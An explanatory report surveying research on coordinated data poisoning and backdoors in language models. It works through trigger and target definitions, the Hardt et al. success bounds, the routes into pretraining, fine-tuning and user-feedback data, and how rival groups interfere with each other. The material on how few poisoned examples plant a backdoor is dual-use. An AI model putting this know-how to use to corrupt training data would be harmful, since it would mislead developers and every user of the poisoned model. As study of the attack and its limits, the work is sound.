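# Data poisoning of large language models by small coordinated groups of contributors

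## What coordinated data poisoning is and how contributed data reaches a language model

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data to change how the trained model behaves. A language model learns from text supplied by a very large number of people and organisations, and each contributor has some influence on the model, usually too little to notice. In coordinated data poisoning, a group of contributors agree on a change to their data and each makes it.

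A platform might train a model to read freelancers' résumés and tag each one with skills. Some of the freelancers agree to insert the same unusual character into their résumés and to claim the same skill. After training on everybody's résumés, the model tends to assign that skill to any résumé containing the character, whatever else is in it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues studied this case in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), using almost thirty thousand résumés from a real gig platform and more than two thousand training runs of a small language model. When the group could change both a résumé's text and its skill label, fewer than a hundred altered résumés gave a near-perfect result. When it could change only the text, it could use only résumés that already had the wanted label, and the plan took a few hundred. No freelancers took part in the study; the researchers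 altered the résumés themselves, as in nearly all research on this subject.

### The basic terms

Suppose a cooking site holds 10,000 recipes from 2,000 cooks and trains a model to sort recipes into starters, main courses and desserts. Twenty of the cooks each add the nonsense word "zumble" to one of their soup recipes and file the recipe under desserts. These cooks are a *collective*, a group of contributors who change their data according to a shared plan. "Zumble" is their *signal*, which security researchers call a *trigger*, and "dessert" is their *target*. The other 9,980 recipes are *clean data*.

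If the trained model classifies soup recipes as desserts whenever they mention zumble, and sorts all other recipes as before, it has a *backdoor*. The site's owners could test the model on many ordinary recipes without finding the backdoor, because no ordinary recipe contains the word. Poisoning doesn't always produce a backdoor. A group might instead want the model to call every soup a dessert, with no signal needed, which would be much easier to spot.

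The *success rate* is the share of test inputs carrying the signal on which the model gives the target. To measure it, one takes recipes the model has not seen, puts the word into every one of them and counts. If 170 out of 200 come out as desserts, the success rate is 85 per cent. Hardt and colleagues write this as

S(α) = Pr[ f(g(x)) = y* ]

where x is an ordinary input, g(x) is the same input with the signal added, f is the trained model, y* is the target, and α is the *participating fraction*, the collective's share of the whole. Some of the 200 test recipes will be desserts anyway, so the figure means little without the model's answers to the same recipes before anyone added the word.

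An attack on a chatbot can target any behaviour, such as answering in another language, and researchers have to decide whether each answer counts as a success. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, inspected the answers by hand. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used another language model to judge the answers and checked a sample of its judgements. Success rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

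In the cooking example, 20 of the 10,000 recipes are altered, so the *poison count* is 20 and the *poison rate* is 0.2 per cent. The participating fraction is 0.2 per cent if one counts recipes but 1 per cent if one counts cooks. Hardt and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating each person as one data point. Real contributors can supply many data points each, and one cook could supply all 20 altered recipes.

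A poison rate also depends on the total it is measured against. In one set-up, Sanderson and colleagues report a rate of 2 per cent of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. That is 90 examples, or about 0.4 per cent of the full set of 24,500. The same count also gives a lower rate in a larger dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put 250 poisoned documents into the training data of models of several sizes. These documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which has 13 billion. A small group can hold its count steady but cannot control how much other data a company collects, so it matters a great deal to the group whether the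 count or the rate decides the outcome.

### The stages of training and who supplies the data

Companies train a large language model in stages, and a contributor who can reach one stage may have no access to another.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in documents from the web and elsewhere, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. A poisoned example at this stage is a document. Its author needs no relationship with the company and only has to publish it somewhere that the company's crawler visits or that a public dataset includes.

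OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model released that September, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. It lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, which collected pages from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The sites range from patent and research repositories to document-sharing services and community sites. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that a post on an open discussion forum or a public blog may end up in the training data. Almost anyone who writes in public could therefore contribute to pretraining. Companies filter and deduplicate what they gather, so publishing a document does not guarantee that a model will train on it.

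*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the pretrained model to follow instructions. The data are pairs of a prompt x and an example answer y, and training lowers the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the answer after the prompt. This makes the example answers more likely, whether they are good or planted. Annotators write many of the pairs, and companies also generate them with other models. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals who reproduce the work of their own fields. To poison this stage, an attacker would have to write or supply some of the pairs. Souly and colleagues think adversaries could infiltrate outside contractors, but they note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route much less than that of altering web pages.

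*Preference training* uses judgements instead of model answers. For one prompt there are two answers, y⁺ and y⁻, and a person has marked y⁺ as the better. One method first trains a separate *reward model* r, which gives each answer a score, by lowering

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. An algorithm called PPO then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Another method, DPO, does without the reward model and applies the same kind of comparison directly to the language model's own probabilities. Under either method a poisoned example is a judgement turned the wrong way round: for prompts with the trigger, the contributor marks the worse answer as the better one.

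Some of these judgements come from paid reviewers and some from the public. Anthropic trains on conversations that users submit as feedback, those it has flagged for breaking its usage policy, and those of users who have opted in. OpenAI may use individual users' conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. Companies have good reason to want this material, which is cheap and comes from real use, as *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) points out, and makes up for the limits of in-house testing. But it also lets strangers influence a late stage of training. Hillel and colleagues found that a single user, using only prompts and up or down votes, could plant false facts in a model for everyone who later used it. In their experiments with invented facts, the poisoned examples made up a tenth of a training set of only 2,000. That is surely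 a much larger share than one person would contribute at a big provider, though a group of users voting together would come closer to it.

Not every late stage has this kind of opening. Some reinforcement learning scores the model's answers with an automatic rule, such as whether a calculation is correct, and Sanderson and colleagues observe that this leaves no outside preference labels to corrupt. Suppliers are also less closely tied to particular stages than this account suggests. Anthropic may use the same material at more than one stage and again for later models, and OpenAI does not disclose which sources it uses at which stage. Outsiders usually cannot tell at which stage a document was used, or whether it was used at all.

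### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots can also search the web while they compose an answer, which is called *retrieval*. People often mistake its effects for those of training. In retrieval, the text of the web page is added to the user's question, and the model's parameters don't change. If the page's owner deletes a planted sentence, later answers that draw on the new version of the page won't be affected by it. Deleting a document after the model has trained on it doesn't remove its effect, because the pattern is already in the parameters and the model no longer has access to the document.

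Search and training also differ in timing. OpenAI's crawler gathered pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, so a page first published in September could influence that model's answers through search, but not through the initial training. OpenAI runs a separate crawler for search results, and site owners can allow one crawler and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one altered page can end up in both search results and training data. Because a chatbot may have found a planted claim through search, repeating it does not by itself show data poisoning, which in this report refers only to training.

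### Who the parties are

Poisoned examples can come from several arrangements of people. One person may run many accounts and post the same pattern from all of them. This looks like a crowd from outside, but the person doesn't have to persuade anyone or worry that others will misunderstand the plan. Most security research assumes this kind of actor. Souly and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples, and they do not factor the number of names behind those examples into their experiments.

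A collective, in the strict sense, is many people following one plan, each in control of their own data. It faces problems that one person with many accounts does not. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group whose members intend to put a certain word at the top of a document. Some use a similar word by mistake, others put the right word at the end, and a few may be infiltrators.

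Contributors may also form independent groups that do not know of each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) imagine fans trying to move a little-known musician up a platform's recommendations while other users try to make the same recommendations worse in protest at a company policy. With language models, the groups may even poison different datasets. Sanderson and colleagues consider one adversary who poisons the fine-tuning data and another who poisons the preference data, neither aware of the other's goal or budget.

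Groups may also have opposed aims, as when one wants a film promoted and another wants it suppressed. Opposed groups may know about each other, and groups that aren't opposed can still interfere with each other's effects on the model. Even groups with the same overall objective may pursue it through different tactics and immediate goals. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the climate movement as an example.

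Most experiments reduce all of this to edits of a single dataset. For their study of two collectives, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues took 20,000 résumés for training, assigned a portion to each imaginary group, inserted that group's character, changed the labels and trained a model on the lot. The theory does the same thing in symbols. In *Sync or Sink* the training data are a mixture,

P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + (1 − α₁ − α₂)P₀

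where P₀ is the distribution of the unaltered data, P₁ is what the group's members produce when they follow the plan, and P₂ is something else. P₂ may come from a rival group or from members of the same group who got the instructions wrong, and the mathematics is identical. A "party" in these papers is thus a data distribution and not a person.

Because of this, a result about one arrangement carries over to any other that would produce the same data. It also means that the experiments don't address recruitment, trust, or whether a group would change its plan on discovering a rival. The groups are usually random samples of the population, which is another simplification, since the fans of one musician or the members of one trade surely write and rate things differently from everybody else. Battiloro and colleagues assume random groups in their main results and show that their guarantees weaken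 gradually as a group departs from that assumption.

### Two research traditions

Two bodies of research study these edits, and until recently they had little contact. Security researchers treat data poisoning as an attack. An adversary with a limited budget inserts a trigger, the developer is the defender, and the attack success rate measures the damage. The other tradition comes from the social sciences. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces it back to the classic problem of free-riding, where people leave the work of a common cause to others. Later work covered data strikes and "data leverage", the idea that users can bargain with the data they supply, and led to the formal model of Hardt and colleagues. Researchers in this tradition write of collectives, signals and success, and they see a group pursuing its legitimate interests against a firm with different objectives. Hardt and colleagues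 call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", while granting that it is technically close to research on poisoning and backdoors. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues go further and object to the words "attacker" and "defender", because these assume that the system deserves defending. They accept that some groups will use the same methods for bad ends. The same edit affects training in the same way whatever the contributor's motive, so findings from either tradition can inform the other wherever the edits are alike.

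The two-collectives study used a small text classifier and a film recommender, and found that a group that succeeded almost every time on its own could fail most of the time once a second group was active. How far this holds for large language models is less certain. Karan and colleagues left those models, along with other datasets and tasks, to future work. They expected similarly striking effects in larger models, because earlier research suggested that more complex models are easier to influence with small amounts of data, but they did not test this.

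## Why a small group can be enough

A group that supplies one training example in a hundred has little influence on how a model treats ordinary inputs, but it can have far more influence on inputs that contain its signal. If nobody else on the cooking site writes "zumble", everything the model learns about that word comes from the group. Hardt and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem that gives a minimum success rate for a group of any size. That minimum depends as much on the rarity of the signal as on the number of members.

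### The model

With a single group, the training mixture has only two parts,

P = αP₁ + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ is again the ordinary data and P₁ the group's. The group is strongest when its members control both the input and its label. Each member then takes an ordinary example (x, y), adds the signal to x and replaces the label with the target, which gives (g(x), y*). All the inputs that this can produce make up the *signal set*, X₁. Success, S(α), has the same definition as before.

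The theorem also needs an assumption about how the company learns. Hardt and colleagues start with an ideal learner, called the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows P exactly and gives every input its most probable label. No real training run produces one, but the assumption makes it possible to work out the model's answers from the data alone.

How much competition the group faces depends on the ordinary data. The *signal overlap*, P₀(X₁), is the share of ordinary inputs that already contain the signal or something the model cannot tell from it. If the site's software turns every unusual dash into a hyphen, a group that plants an unusual dash is competing with every hyphen on the site. The *suboptimality gap*, Δ, measures how much more strongly ordinary data link the signal to some other label than to the target. Suppose that 60 per cent of the ordinary recipes with the signal are main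 courses and 30 per cent are desserts. The gap for the target "dessert" is then 0.3. It would be 0 if dessert were already the most common label, and 1 if all these recipes had the same other label. In symbols,

Δ = max over x in X₁ of [ max over y of P₀(y | x) − P₀(y* | x) ]

so the input in the signal set that is least favourable to the group determines the gap.

### Deriving the bound

Take a single input x from the signal set. The probability that the mixture gives to x together with the target label is

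αP₁(x) + (1 − α)P₀(x)P₀(y* | x)

because all of the group's examples have the target label and some ordinary ones may have it too. For any rival label y the probability is only (1 − α)P₀(x)P₀(y | x), since no member uses a rival label. The ideal learner picks the target if the target's probability is larger than that of every rival. Writing Δₓ for the gap at this particular input, that condition is

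αP₁(x) > (1 − α)P₀(x)Δₓ

or, after dividing both sides by αP₁(x), c(x) < 1, where

c(x) = ((1 − α)/α) · (P₀(x)/P₁(x)) · Δₓ

The quantity c(x) is the strength of the competition at x relative to the group's contribution. The group succeeds wherever c(x) is below 1.

Adding the signal to ordinary test inputs produces the same distribution of inputs as P₁, so S(α) is at least the probability under P₁ that c(x) < 1. Since c(x) is never negative, the share of inputs on which it reaches 1 or more cannot exceed its average. Success is therefore at least 1 minus the average of c(x). In taking that average one weights each input by P₁(x), which cancels the P₁(x) in the denominator and leaves the sum of P₀(x)Δₓ over the signal set, multiplied by (1 − α)/α. That sum is at most P₀(X₁)Δ, and so

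S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · P₀(X₁) · Δ

A real classifier falls short of the ideal, and the symbol ε measures by how much. At an input with the signal, the classifier behaves as if the label probabilities were slightly different from the true ones, by at most ε. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.) A narrow lead for the target could disappear in an error of this size, so the proof requires a lead of more than ε/(1 − ε). Repeating the same steps with the stricter requirement gives the full bound:

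S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · P₀(X₁) · ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0 the last fraction is simply Δ. As ε grows the fraction grows, and the guarantee weakens.

The formula in the 2023 conference version of the paper subtracted ε/(1 − ε) as a separate term. Hardt and colleagues later corrected it and credited Etienne Gauthier with finding the mistake. Karan and colleagues use the corrected form in *Sync or Sink*. Battiloro and colleagues prove a bound for several groups that reduces to the single-group result when there is only one group.

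### Size against rarity

Suppose the group supplies 100 of the site's 10,000 recipes, so that α is 1 per cent and (1 − α)/α is 99. Assume the worst gap, Δ = 1, and an ideal learner, ε = 0. If the signal occurs in 0.01 per cent of ordinary recipes, the bound is 1 − 99 × 0.0001 = 0.9901, which guarantees a success rate of about 99 per cent. If it occurs in 0.5 per cent of them, the bound for the same 100 recipes is 1 − 99 × 0.005 = 0.505, or about 50 per cent.

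If α is the group's share of all examples and the overlap is the share of ordinary examples that contain the signal, then the overlap multiplied by (1 − α)/α gives the number of ordinary examples with the signal for each example from the group. For the group's 100 recipes, there is about one ordinary recipe with the rarer signal, or about 50 with the more common one.

One can also turn the formula round and ask how large a group has to be for a given success rate S*. Hardt and colleagues call the smallest sufficient size the *critical mass*. For an ideal learner it is at most

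P₀(X₁)Δ / (1 − S* + P₀(X₁)Δ)

The table gives both results for Δ = 1.

| Share of ordinary data with the signal | Success guaranteed to a 1% group | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.1% |

For rare signals, the required group size is almost proportional to the overlap, so a signal half as common needs a group about half as large. A group that can invent its own signal has an advantage because it can choose a rare one, but not every group can do this. Hardt and colleagues mention a group that wants a better outcome for a vulnerable part of the population, in which case belonging to that part is in effect the signal. If that part makes up 5 per cent of the population and the gap is 1, the group must include a third of the population to guarantee 90 per cent success.

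A low critical mass also helps a group overcome free-riding, as Hardt and colleagues show with a simple calculation. Suppose a person gives up c by joining, members gain S(α), the group's success rate, and outsiders gain a fraction γ of that. Joining is then worthwhile once S(α) exceeds c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining becomes worthwhile when the success rate passes 40 per cent, and from then on the group can grow without further persuasion. If the signal is rare, a handful of committed people might reach that point.

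The guarantee is a lower bound, and a group may do much better. If the 50 competing recipes were spread over the signal set in the same way as the group's 100, the group would outnumber them on every input, and the ideal learner would always give the target. The bound is lower because the competing recipes could instead cluster and cancel the group's advantage on about half of the inputs.

If the signal never occurs in ordinary data, the overlap is zero and the bound guarantees complete success to a group of any size, even a single member. This follows from assuming an ideal learner, for which one example is enough when nothing contradicts it. The formula therefore shows why a small group can be enough, but not how many examples a real model needs or whether that number has to grow with the dataset. If ordinary data contain the signal at a steady rate, the group has to grow in proportion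 to the dataset because the number of competing examples grows too. Adding ordinary data creates no such competition if the signal never occurs in them. Hardt and colleagues cite an earlier result by Manoj and Blum, who showed that a fixed number of poisoned points can create a backdoor in a two-label classifier if the model has enough capacity to memorise them.

### When members control only the text

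If members cannot change labels, only those whose examples already have the target label add the signal. The signal then appears in fewer of the group's examples, but always with the target label. The other members leave their examples unchanged, and these still provide ordinary evidence for other labels.

The bound for this case needs one more quantity, p, a minimum for how often the target occurs naturally. Whatever the input, ordinary data must give the target label a probability of at least p. For an ideal learner,

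S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · P₀(X₁)

The same reasoning applies here. At an input x with the signal, the group's evidence for the target is now at least αp times the share of ordinary inputs that the signal would turn into x. The evidence for any rival label is at most (1 − p)P₀(x).

For the same 1 per cent group, whose signal occurs in 0.01 per cent of ordinary data, the guarantee is 99 per cent if p is 50 per cent, 91 per cent if p is 10 per cent, and 1 per cent if p is 1 per cent. The condition on p is hard to meet because it applies to every input, and there will usually be some résumés on which a given skill is very unlikely. Hardt and colleagues suggest restricting the analysis to a large part of the data, say 99 per cent, on which p is higher, and accepting a small penalty for the rest.

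### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues used the freelancers' résumés to test whether real training behaves like this. They trained their model, DistilBERT, on 25,000 of the 29,783 résumés to predict which of ten software and IT skills belong to each, and kept the rest for testing. They cut the first 20 words from every résumé because the dataset's creators had taken the skill labels from the opening lines, which would have made the task too easy. After five epochs (passes through the training data), 93.8 per cent of the skills the model assigned were correct, and it assigned 88.9 per cent of those it should have.

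The researchers simulated the group by taking a random fraction of the training set. As the group's signal, they inserted a small dash, which no résumé in the collection used, after every 20 words. They tried three targets: database administrator, which applied to 11 per cent of the résumés, web developer (23 per cent) and software developer (50 per cent). They then put the dash in every test résumé and counted how often the model included the target among its predicted skills and how often it ranked the target first.

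When the group changed both text and label, it consistently controlled the model's output by altering well under 0.5 per cent of the training set, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it changed only text, the model reliably included the target once the dash was in about a tenth of the résumés with the target label. For the three targets, that was about 1, 2 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset, or from under 300 to about 1,250 résumés. Changing only text did not reliably get the target ranked first.

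Hardt and colleagues suspected that p was too small for that. They replaced some of the training labels with random ones, which gives every résumé some chance of having the target label and weakens the link between the rest of its text and its label. Even a small share of random labels greatly raised the text-only group's success at getting first place. Placing the dash every 10 words or every 50 made little difference, as one would expect if the signal's rarity is what matters. Success rose with the number of epochs, which fits the role of ε, because a better-trained model is closer to the ideal learner and picks up the group's pattern more faithfully. A company therefore can't expect more thorough training to remove the problem.

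The experiment confirms the direction of these effects but not the group size the theory predicts. For a symbol that nobody else uses, the theory requires almost no group. The threshold of around a hundred résumés comes from how this particular model learns from a limited number of examples. The researchers also tried RoBERTa, a larger model of the same kind, but it classified résumés no more accurately, and they report no results for a group acting on it.

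### Erasing a signal

A group may instead want the model to ignore some information. Creators might want a video's length not to affect its ranking, or applicants might want a decision not to depend on a demographic detail. Here g(x) is the input x with that information removed, and the group succeeds on x if f(x) = f(g(x)), meaning that the model gives the same answer with or without it.

Members leave their inputs unchanged, and each replaces their label with the one most probable given g(x) alone. Choosing that label requires information about the whole population, which no single user has, but members can estimate it by pooling their data. Hardt and colleagues regard this pooling as a separate advantage of acting together.

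How hard the task is depends on how much the unwanted information really says about the label. They measure this by τ, the average over ordinary inputs of the largest difference between P₀(y | x) and P₀(y | g(x)). For an ideal learner,

S(α) ≥ 1 − 2 · ((1 − α)/α) · τ

A 1 per cent group has no guarantee of erasing a signal unless τ is below about 0.005. If τ is 0.01, which is still very small, guaranteeing 90 per cent success takes about 17 per cent of the population, whereas planting a rare signal took 0.1 per cent. Erasing takes a larger group because the group must outweigh everybody else's labels on ordinary inputs, while a planted signal appears in inputs where the group has almost no competition. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the learner isn't ideal. The full formula subtracts ε/((1 − ε)α), so for a 1 per cent group an ε of only 0.5 per cent lowers the guarantee by 50 percentage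 points. Hardt and colleagues tested only planting, so the result on erasing remains theoretical.

### What the bounds leave out

A small ε is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the proof requires the classifier to be nearly ideal on the inputs that contain the signal. High overall accuracy doesn't establish this. An otherwise perfect classifier could ignore a 1 per cent group completely, so that the group achieved nothing, and still lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on the training distribution.

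Members would also struggle to calculate their own guarantee. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) argues that a group does not, in practice, have access to the quantities in the 2023 bounds. An invented word is almost certainly rare, but for a common phrase or a topic, members would have to estimate the overlap and the gap from whatever data they can pool.

Applying the bounds to large language models raises a more basic difficulty. The bounds apply to a fixed list of labels, and an attack succeeds when its target is the most probable label. A chatbot writes a sequence of tokens, usually choosing each partly at random, and many differently worded answers could count as the behaviour the group wants. The formula could be applied to a single token by treating the next token as the label and the preceding text as the input, but this would guarantee nothing about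 a whole answer. Unlike the ideal learner, which already knows the right probabilities for every input, a language model also has to generalise from the poisoned examples to prompts that differ from them in many ways, because long texts rarely repeat exactly.

Hardt and colleagues analyse gradient descent, the family of methods used to train language models. Each step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the average error. To steer the parameters to a chosen setting, a group must supply data that pull against the ordinary data with (1 − α)/α times their average strength, where α is the group's share of the data, and add a pull of its own. In theory the group can reach any setting as long as the ordinary pull stays small along the way. But it has to see the current model and choose fresh data at every step. That is conceivable in federated learning, where many devices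 jointly train one model, but hardly so for people whose web pages a crawler collected months earlier. *Crowding Out The Noise* starts from this version of the theory and finds that training methods designed to protect individual privacy make groups less effective.

### How the training algorithm changes the result

Two companies could train on the same poisoned data and end up with models that behave differently if they use different training methods. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ideal learner with several real training methods, and group size alone no longer predicted success.

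Some of these methods aim to make a model work well for minorities in the data as well as on average. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a rough classifier, finds the examples that it gets wrong, multiplies their weight by a factor λ and trains a new classifier. A small group's examples are likely to be among the mistakes, because their labels contradict most of what the rough classifier has learned. The method treats the group as a neglected minority and increases its influence. Ben-Dov and colleagues express this as an effective size,

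α_eff = α · (λE₁ + 1 − E₁) / (λE + 1 − E)

where E₁ is the rough classifier's error rate on the group's examples and E is its error rate on all examples. Suppose λ is 20 and the rough classifier is wrong on 90 per cent of the group's examples and 10 per cent of all examples. A 1 per cent group then counts as if it were about 6 per cent. A large group can lose by the same rule. If it makes up 30 per cent of the data, the rough classifier may learn its pattern straight away and be wrong on only 2 per cent of its examples, and the group then counts as only about 14 per cent.

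Ben-Dov and colleagues found this reversal in experiments on artificial data and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In the photographs, the signal was a change in pixel values too faint to see. Small groups did better against Just Train Twice and a similar method than against ordinary training. The advantage disappeared when the group's share reached about 20 per cent of the artificial data or 10 per cent of the photographs.

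The decision to stop training can matter even more. The CVaR-DRO training method repeatedly gives more weight to the examples the model currently gets most wrong. When a group controlled 30 per cent of a set of bird photographs, its success rate under this method swung between almost zero and almost 100 per cent from one epoch to the next. Companies commonly choose the stopping point by measuring accuracy on a separate validation set. When that set contained none of the group's data, the most accurate model was one on which the group had no success. When it did contain the group's data, the group's share of the validation set affected the outcome far more than its share of the training set. Under ordinary training, the validation set made little difference. A group with 10 per cent of the training photographs succeeded almost completely, while the success rate of a group with 0.1 per cent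 never exceeded 40 per cent, even when it controlled the whole validation set.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard version of gradient descent, tends to learn simple patterns first and may never learn complicated ones, which can help a group. In one artificial dataset, the model could predict the label from either a simple rule or a complicated pattern of bands, and the group planted its signal in the bands. The group did better when there were more bands. Ben-Dov and colleagues explain that a model that fails to learn the complicated pattern also misses the ordinary evidence in it, so the group's signal competes with less evidence than the overlap in the raw data would suggest.

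The same preference can also work against a group. In another experiment, each example combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the group planted its signal in 100 of 5,000 photographs. When the digit alone was enough to predict the label, the model made little use of the photograph and largely failed to learn the signal. The group's success rose as the digit became less informative and the model had to use the photographs. A rare signal is therefore of little use in a part of the input that the model does not need to learn from.

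All these experiments used image classifiers or artificial data. Ben-Dov and colleagues list DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback, both forms of preference training, among the methods whose effect on groups still needs study.

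## What theory predicts when several groups act at once

An invented word gives a group an advantage only while nobody else uses it. If a second group of cooks also adopts "zumble" but files its recipes under main courses, the first group faces competition on inputs where it used to have almost none. How much this matters depends on the second group's size, how often its recipes contain the first group's signal, and the label it wants.

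### A second group in the mixture

*Sync or Sink*, by Karan and colleagues, uses a mixture in which the first group supplies a fraction α₁ of the data, the second group a fraction α₂, and ordinary contributors the rest. The paper measures the signal overlap, P₂(X₁), and the suboptimality gap, Δ₂, for the first group's signal and target on the second group's examples in the same way as on ordinary ones.

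At an input x that contains the signal, an ideal learner is certain to give the first group's target if

α₁P₁(x) > α₂P₂(x)Δ₂ + (1 − α₁ − α₂)P₀(x)Δ₀

where Δ₀ is the gap in the ordinary data. The remaining steps are those of the single-group proof, and the result is Theorem 3 of the paper, which for an ideal learner reads

S(α₁) ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) · P₂(X₁) · Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) · P₀(X₁) · Δ₀

For a classifier with error ε, ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε) replaces each Δ, as it did for a single group.

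The last term is the familiar competition from ordinary data. The middle term is new, and it is the second group's relative size multiplied by the overlap and the gap. If the two groups are equally large, the gap is 1 and the learner is ideal, the loss from the second group equals the overlap. That loss is 0 if none of the second group's examples contain the first group's signal, 0.25 if a quarter of them do, and 1 if all of them do. In the last case, the guarantee is only that success will be at least zero, which is always true.

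This term depends only on the ratio of the two groups' sizes, so in the bound, two groups with 0.1 per cent of the data each harm each other as much as two groups with 10 per cent each. With values like those in the paper's illustration, where the groups together supply 30 per cent of the data, and with the overlap and the gap both set to 0.25, the first group has a guarantee of about 94 per cent if the groups are equal. The guarantee falls to about 69 per cent if the first group has 5 per cent of the data and the other has 25.

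The overlap can also be lopsided. For example, the first group might always plant "zumble", while an equally large second group picks one of four invented words at random for each recipe, one of which is "zumble". A quarter of the second group's recipes then contain the first group's signal, but all of the first group's recipes contain one of the second group's. If the groups use opposing labels and ordinary data doesn't compete with them, the bound guarantees the first group a 75 per cent success rate and the second group nothing. With an ideal learner, the first group would always succeed, because it outnumbers the second by four to one on recipes with "zumble". The second group would succeed 75 per cent of the time, when it uses one of its other three words.

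In this example, the first group's guarantee drops by 25 percentage points, but its success does not drop. The loss term therefore does not predict the *interaction effect*, the difference between a group's success when it acts alone and when others act too.

Groups that can change only their text are more vulnerable to interference from a second group. For an ideal learner, their loss from the second group is divided by p, the minimum probability that ordinary data give to the target. If p is 10 per cent, an overlap of 0.05 with an equally large rival reduces the guarantee by half instead of a twentieth. A rival with the same restriction does less harm because only its members with the right label can add the signal, which keeps the overlap small.

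Karan and colleagues use the theorem to explain earlier experiments in which two groups spoiled each other's results despite planting different characters. The overlap is large if the model treats the two characters as nearly the same. They did not measure whether it does, so the explanation is plausible but does not yet test the theorem.

### More groups, and groups that agree

Each additional group adds a loss term of the same form, so small overlaps add up. Suppose five equal groups want five different labels, and each group's signal appears in a tenth of every other group's examples. Each group's guarantee then falls by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) derive a similar bound that omits the loss terms for groups with the same target. If two of the other four groups want the same label as a given group,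 that group's loss falls to 0.2.

In both bounds, a second group with the same goal can at best leave the first group's success unchanged. The gap in *Sync or Sink* cannot fall below zero, because it compares the target with the most probable label, which may be the target itself. A second group that plants the same signal with the same label therefore contributes a loss of zero, even if it is ten times as large as the first. Both bounds leave out the help such a group can give, since an ideal learner counts examples regardless of which group supplied them.

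### A race at each planted input

Battiloro and colleagues' 2026 framework for any number of groups counts the help a group gets from its allies. It determines whether the group wins at each input instead of averaging over the inputs. The framework generalises the single-group one in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*. In the single-group version, the group wins at each planted input once it is large enough to overcome that input's resistance, so guaranteed success rises in steps as the group grows.

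With several groups, group c captures the planted input x if

α_c p_c(x) − Σ α_d Δ_d(x) − α₀Δ₀(x) − r − ε/(1 − ε) > 0

Here p_c(x) is the share of group c's altered examples that are identical to x, so the first term is the group's own weight at that input. The sum runs over all other groups d, where Δ_d(x) is the share of group d's examples that pair x with the strongest rival label, minus the share that pair x with group c's target. The next term makes the same comparison for the ordinary data, which make up a fraction α₀ of the total. The term r allows for the uncertainty due to limited data. Theorem 3.1 of the paper guarantees the group a success rate equal to the share of its inputs for which this condition holds, minus a small correction for sampling.

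Each Δ combines the overlap and the gap of the earlier bound, but the comparison is only with labels other than the target, so the resulting conflict can be negative. If another group pairs x with the same target, subtracting its negative conflict adds to the first group's lead. A group that never produces x has a conflict of zero.

The last term models classifier error by treating the classifier as an ideal learner whose training data includes a fraction ε of arbitrary data. In the worst case, all the arbitrary data pair x with one rival label. The group's lead then shrinks to (1 − ε) times its size and must still exceed ε, so the threshold for the original lead is ε/(1 − ε).

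### One case worked through

Suppose 100 of the cooking site's 10,000 recipes come from a group that links "zumble" to desserts, and 60 come from a second group that uses the same word. Another 30 recipes, all main courses from ordinary cooks, happen to contain it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the model treats all recipes with this word as the same input. The table leaves out the allowance for limited data.

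| | No second group | Second group wants "main course" | Second group wants "dessert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's own weight | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Second group | 0 | −0.006 | +0.006 |
| Ordinary recipes | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Lead before classifier error | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

An ideal learner answers "dessert" in all three cases. With a rival, however, the first group leads by only ten recipes, and small changes elsewhere can reverse the result. If 50 ordinary main courses contained the word instead of 30, the first group would lose, 100 recipes to 110. If the classifier's error is half a per cent, the group needs a lead of about 0.005 to be guaranteed success, which it has on its own but not against the rival. At an error of 1 per cent, it needs a lead of about 0.010, which it has only with an ally.

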